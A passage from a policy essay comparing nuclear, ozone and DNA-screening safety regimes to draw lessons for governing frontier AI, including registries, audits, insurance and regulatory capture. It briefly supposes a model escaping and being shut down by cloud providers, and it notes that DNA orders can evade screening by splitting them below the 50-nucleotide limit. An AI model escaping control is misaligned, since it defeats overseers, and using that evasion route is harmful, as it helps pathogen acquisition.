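The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans for conflicts.

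Suppose a developer's plan said it would ask cloud companies to shut down any escaped copy of its model within an hour, while a cloud company's plan said it would wait for a court order. Comparing the two plans would reveal the mismatch before a model escaped. Drills and real incidents would show where the plans needed changing.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

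The registry would help most with the responsibility gap, because each organisation would have to state its part in advance. It would also give the authority access to some private reasoning. It would help less with the authority gap, since companies would still choose their own triggers and a worried employee would have no more power than before. The judgement-proof problem limits how much a bond could narrow the incentive gap.

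Mengesha supports the proposed registry with Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay. Mengesha attributes the collapse to each player's doubts about what the others would do, which a registry could reduce. But the players, who were students, had announced their pledges beforehand and broke them anyway. Publishing plans without a penalty for breaking them might therefore achieve little when nobody knows where the danger begins. Mengesha has not tested the registry, and asks only that people judge it by whether it improves on the present lack of coordination.

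### Where AI differs from nuclear power

Nuclear regulators and public health agencies already have some of the tools that Mengesha wants for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for accidents, on which Fukushima received the top rating of 7. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Such rules need clear categories, which harm from AI often doesn't fit. A cyberattack can turn into a biological danger, and psychological harm to a chatbot's users may build up too slowly for anyone to call it an incident.

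The point at which a plant becomes dangerous is also easier to find. TEPCO's engineers could measure the ground and see that a 10-metre wave would be disastrous. An AI company has no comparable way to measure which model would be the first it could not control.

The information gap is also wider for AI than for nuclear power, at least until governments place their own evaluators inside the developers. Government scientists published the warning about Fukushima, and anybody could have asked TEPCO how high the resulting wave would be, but the best evidence about an unreleased AI model comes from the developer's own tests. The authority gap is wider too in the United States, where a reactor needs a federal licence but Congress has yet to pass any of the bills that would let a regulator block an AI model.

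Mengesha is also concerned about time. Nuclear regulators and health agencies built trust and common procedures over decades, often after accidents. If AI harms become more severe and leave less time to respond, people cannot safely learn that way and will have to agree on procedures before they know what the emergency will look like. TEPCO had nearly nine years between the forecast and the tsunami, whereas AI companies now release more capable models within months of each other.

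## Have arrangements that combine the three done better?

TEPCO, its regulator and Japan's earthquake scientists had dealt with each other for years before the Fukushima accident, but the plant still flooded. Contact between companies, experts and governments is not enough. Joint control should do better when each group can check the others and its objections can change decisions. American nuclear power after 1979, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the screening of synthetic DNA orders offer some evidence on whether it does.

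### Inspectors from other power plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 alarmed every American utility with a reactor, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

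INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives (26 at the time of the commission's study) and tells them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

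The utilities fund INPO, whose 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies struggle to do. The utilities' mutual insurer charges less for plants with good INPO grades and would probably reconsider covering a utility that left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants separately and can close them.

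The parts of this arrangement worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Unsatisfied with the owner's response, INPO sent more inspectors and letters, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Trout notes that INPO had taken the exceptional step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The other utilities learned that INPO had real power, but forcing change at Peach Bottom had taken more than three years and a government order.

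### Why reactors stopped tripping

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) measured how often American nuclear reactors shut down unexpectedly, using 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. Most of these outages begin with a "scram", the rapid insertion of control rods into the core to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. Compared with the late 1970s, the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 had statistically significant reductions, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

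Ordinary learning is an unlikely explanation, because plants usually improve fastest when they are young, and these improved faster in their second decade. Changes of ownership cannot account for what happened in the 1980s, because the sales began only in the late 1990s. About half of American reactors eventually passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, but *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and found a much smaller effect.

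Money is a better rival explanation, because utilities had a financial reason to prevent unplanned outages whether or not they cared about safety. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing while it is offline, and its owner has to buy electricity elsewhere. David and colleagues estimated that fewer unplanned outages saved the 27 plants with significant improvements about $48 million a year.

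Federal regulation is another possible cause of the improvement. Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat the Three Mile Island accident as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of federal safety regulation. In the late 1980s, the NRC kept several plants closed for years. David and colleagues could not separate the effects of INPO and the NRC. Their study found no statistically significant fall in outage risk at either reactor at Peach Bottom, INPO's most famous success, although the last period in the study began before the plant's management changed.

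So the combination probably reduced everyday failures, though nobody knows how much INPO contributed. The combination's effect on rare disasters is harder to judge. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47, even though it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the meltdown. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin liner. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage during years of inspections.

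American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Insurers' premiums once implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect ten by now, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. Either the risk fell a great deal or the insurers had greatly overestimated it. But we can't conclude from this record that the risk is now tiny. If the true rate were one accident every 2,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 14 percent chance of having none.

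### A treaty that governments could tighten

Experts recognised the threat to the ozone layer well before everyone else. Rowland and Molina warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974, and the chemical industry spent most of the next decade disputing the warning. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if scientists showed that they were harmful, but maintained that the evidence was too weak. It came to support international limits in 1986, the year after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In March 1988, days after a large scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

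Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It originally required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. It also required expert panels to review the science at least every four years, and it let members speed up the agreed cuts by a vote that bound every member without new ratification. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

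Companies covered the cost of developing substitutes for CFCs and passed much of it on to customers. Poorer countries got more time to switch, and richer countries financed a fund that has provided more than $4 billion to help them. National governments enforced the limits on their own producers. The Montreal Protocol also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost both suppliers and customers.

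Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it originally covered. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Part of the explanation is that conditions were unusually favourable. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. This is the case Barrett described, in which one country has reason to pay even if nobody else does. DuPont also had a reason to support a ban. Many companies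 made CFCs, which were cheap, but few could produce the substitutes that a ban would create a market for.

The treaty was still needed despite these advantages. The United States could not have repaired the ozone layer by itself, and without the trade ban, factories might have moved to countries outside the treaty. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, so the treaty also had a check that no member controlled, and cheating was hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

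### Who may buy a gene?

The voluntary consortium of DNA suppliers provided the expertise to screen orders and paid for the screening, but nobody could make other suppliers join. Screening was also poor. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The Counterfactual, a blog, reports that an executive order paused this rule in May 2025, when no country yet legally required suppliers to screen. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, 15 months late. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement will take full effect in October 2027.

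Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and report suspicious orders to the authorities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems by trying to fool them, so suppliers' own assurances will no longer be enough. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

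This arrangement includes all three groups but has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese science news site, reports further criticism from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could stay below the 50-nucleotide limit and split an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and doesn't address ways of altering a pathogen without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to carry it out.

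*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, hopes to see by 2030: more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of those catch a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier has a 72 percent chance of being caught. If the buyer tries five suppliers, the chance that all five catch the order is only 19 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 99.8 percent. Screening is therefore far more useful if suppliers report the orders they refuse and somebody investigates. Preventing buyers from finding out which suppliers are careless also matters, and is another of Sentinel Bio's goals.

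DNA screening has no measurable outcome like the number of scrams or the amount of ozone. Nobody is known to have used mail-order DNA in an attack, but few people have both the skill and the wish to do so, so there would probably be no known attacks even if screening had achieved nothing.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American suppliers have endorsed a stronger law covering the whole market, since careful companies now have to compete with ones that skip the checks. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would create such a law, has been before Congress since January. Many leading American companies already follow the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American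 rules to keep American customers, much as the ozone treaty used trade to bring countries in.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The nuclear and ozone arrangements were the more successful, and they had several things in common.

| Condition | US reactors | CFCs | DNA orders | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Less so as benchtop machines spread | Yes, but others are only months behind |
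| Safety is cheap or profitable | Yes, since outages cost money | Yes, once substitutes existed | Partly, since careless rivals save money | For some measures |
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| A regulator can stop the work | Yes | Yes | Only for federally funded buyers | Not yet in the United States |

The last condition may be the most important, because voluntary schemes have failed badly without it. The National Commission gave two examples. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman called "fundamentally flawed" four years later. Electric utilities persuaded the government to accept a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

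Frontier AI has few producers, which makes inspection practical, but it has no equivalent of the substitutes that companies could sell in place of CFCs. A company may win customers by making its model more reliable, but if it delays a model that might be uncontrollable, it has nothing to sell instead.

Shared reputation is a weaker incentive in AI too. Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, giving each some reason to care about the others' safety. But electric utilities mostly served their own territories at regulated prices, so one could lend engineers to another's struggling plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. The National Commission had a similar worry about oil companies. It also noted that American utilities had kept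 to themselves before 1979 and learned to cooperate only after an accident that could have ruined them all.

The table leaves out measurement, where AI is worst placed. Regulators could count scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and scientists could measure CFCs in the air, so people could see whether the rules were working and tighten them if needed. Nobody can yet measure the danger from an AI model in this way. A good score for everyday reliability can also hide a serious flaw, as the reactor at Three Mile Island with the best record showed.

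### Auditors, resident evaluators and a public backstop

Current proposals for AI are meant to supply the missing conditions. Most begin with independent audits. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies, or evaluators they hire, do most of the work of verifying that powerful models are safe. They want developers to document their decisions about risk throughout development, and a federal body to certify the results. Aviation already works partly this way, since makers of flight software must keep detailed records that regulators can check.

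An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The same rules on choosing and paying auditors could apply to AI companies, although a safety case is much harder to recheck than a smokestack. The White House has demanded that developers hire outside auditors by 31 December, but this leaves the hiring to the companies.

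Evaluators who work inside a company for the government, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see more than a visiting auditor would. The NRC has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants. But access achieves little if the evaluators can't stop anything. According to the National Commission, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years between 1915 and 1963 to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy divided responsibility for submarine safety among three authorities. The managers in charge of cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, while a safety authority enforced the rules. When the commission reported, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under this system, though submarines had improved in other ways too, so the system may not be the only reason. A similar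 division in an AI company would prevent the executive who sets the release date from overruling the people who judge whether the model is safe to train or use.

Compulsory insurance would add inspections by insurers, who have their own money at stake. Trout proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers. The United States already has public backstops of this kind for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

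Suppose again that a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that it buys $20 billion of insurance. The public backstop would cover the remaining $970 billion, at an expected cost to taxpayers of $9.7 billion a year. The backstop would not make the company more careful, because the company could never have paid that money. But it would put the risk in the government's budget every year and give the finance ministry a reason to ask what the evaluators had found. A fee on large training runs, which Trout has also suggested, could pass some of the cost back to developers.

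### When cooperation becomes collusion

People who work closely together may start to protect each other instead of the public. Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed this for much of what went wrong before Fukushima. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of leaving known safety problems unresolved for years and warned that the industry had captured it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO shows its grades to few people outside the utilities, so the public has to trust that someone will act on a bad one.

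Even respected arrangements can deteriorate. In its 2011 report, the National Commission praised aviation regulators for sharing experts with industry, including Boeing employees who could approve technical data on the government's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator and that some of the employees meant to represent the regulator had failed to pass on safety concerns.

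Cooperation between competitors can also break antitrust law. If AI developers agree to delay their next models, they may be preventing a disaster or protecting their profits, and the agreement looks much the same either way. A rule that benefits a company can still be a good one, since DuPont stood to gain from the CFC ban and the ban helped the ozone layer. But when companies stand to gain from a limit, somebody outside the industry should write or approve it and be able to check that it addresses the danger.

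The existing arrangements suggest some safeguards. The National Commission insisted that an oil safety institute be separate from the industry's lobbying organisation, and that government keep its own inspectors and final authority. INPO does not let a utility's employees inspect their own company's plants. For DNA, NIST will test screening systems instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. Trout suggests that the government could regulate a monopoly insurer's premiums to prevent overcharging.

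The courts can help as well. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault even though few tugboats had one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Likewise, a judge might not accept weak standards that the AI industry had agreed on. The threat of liability is useful, but mainly against companies that can pay the damages.
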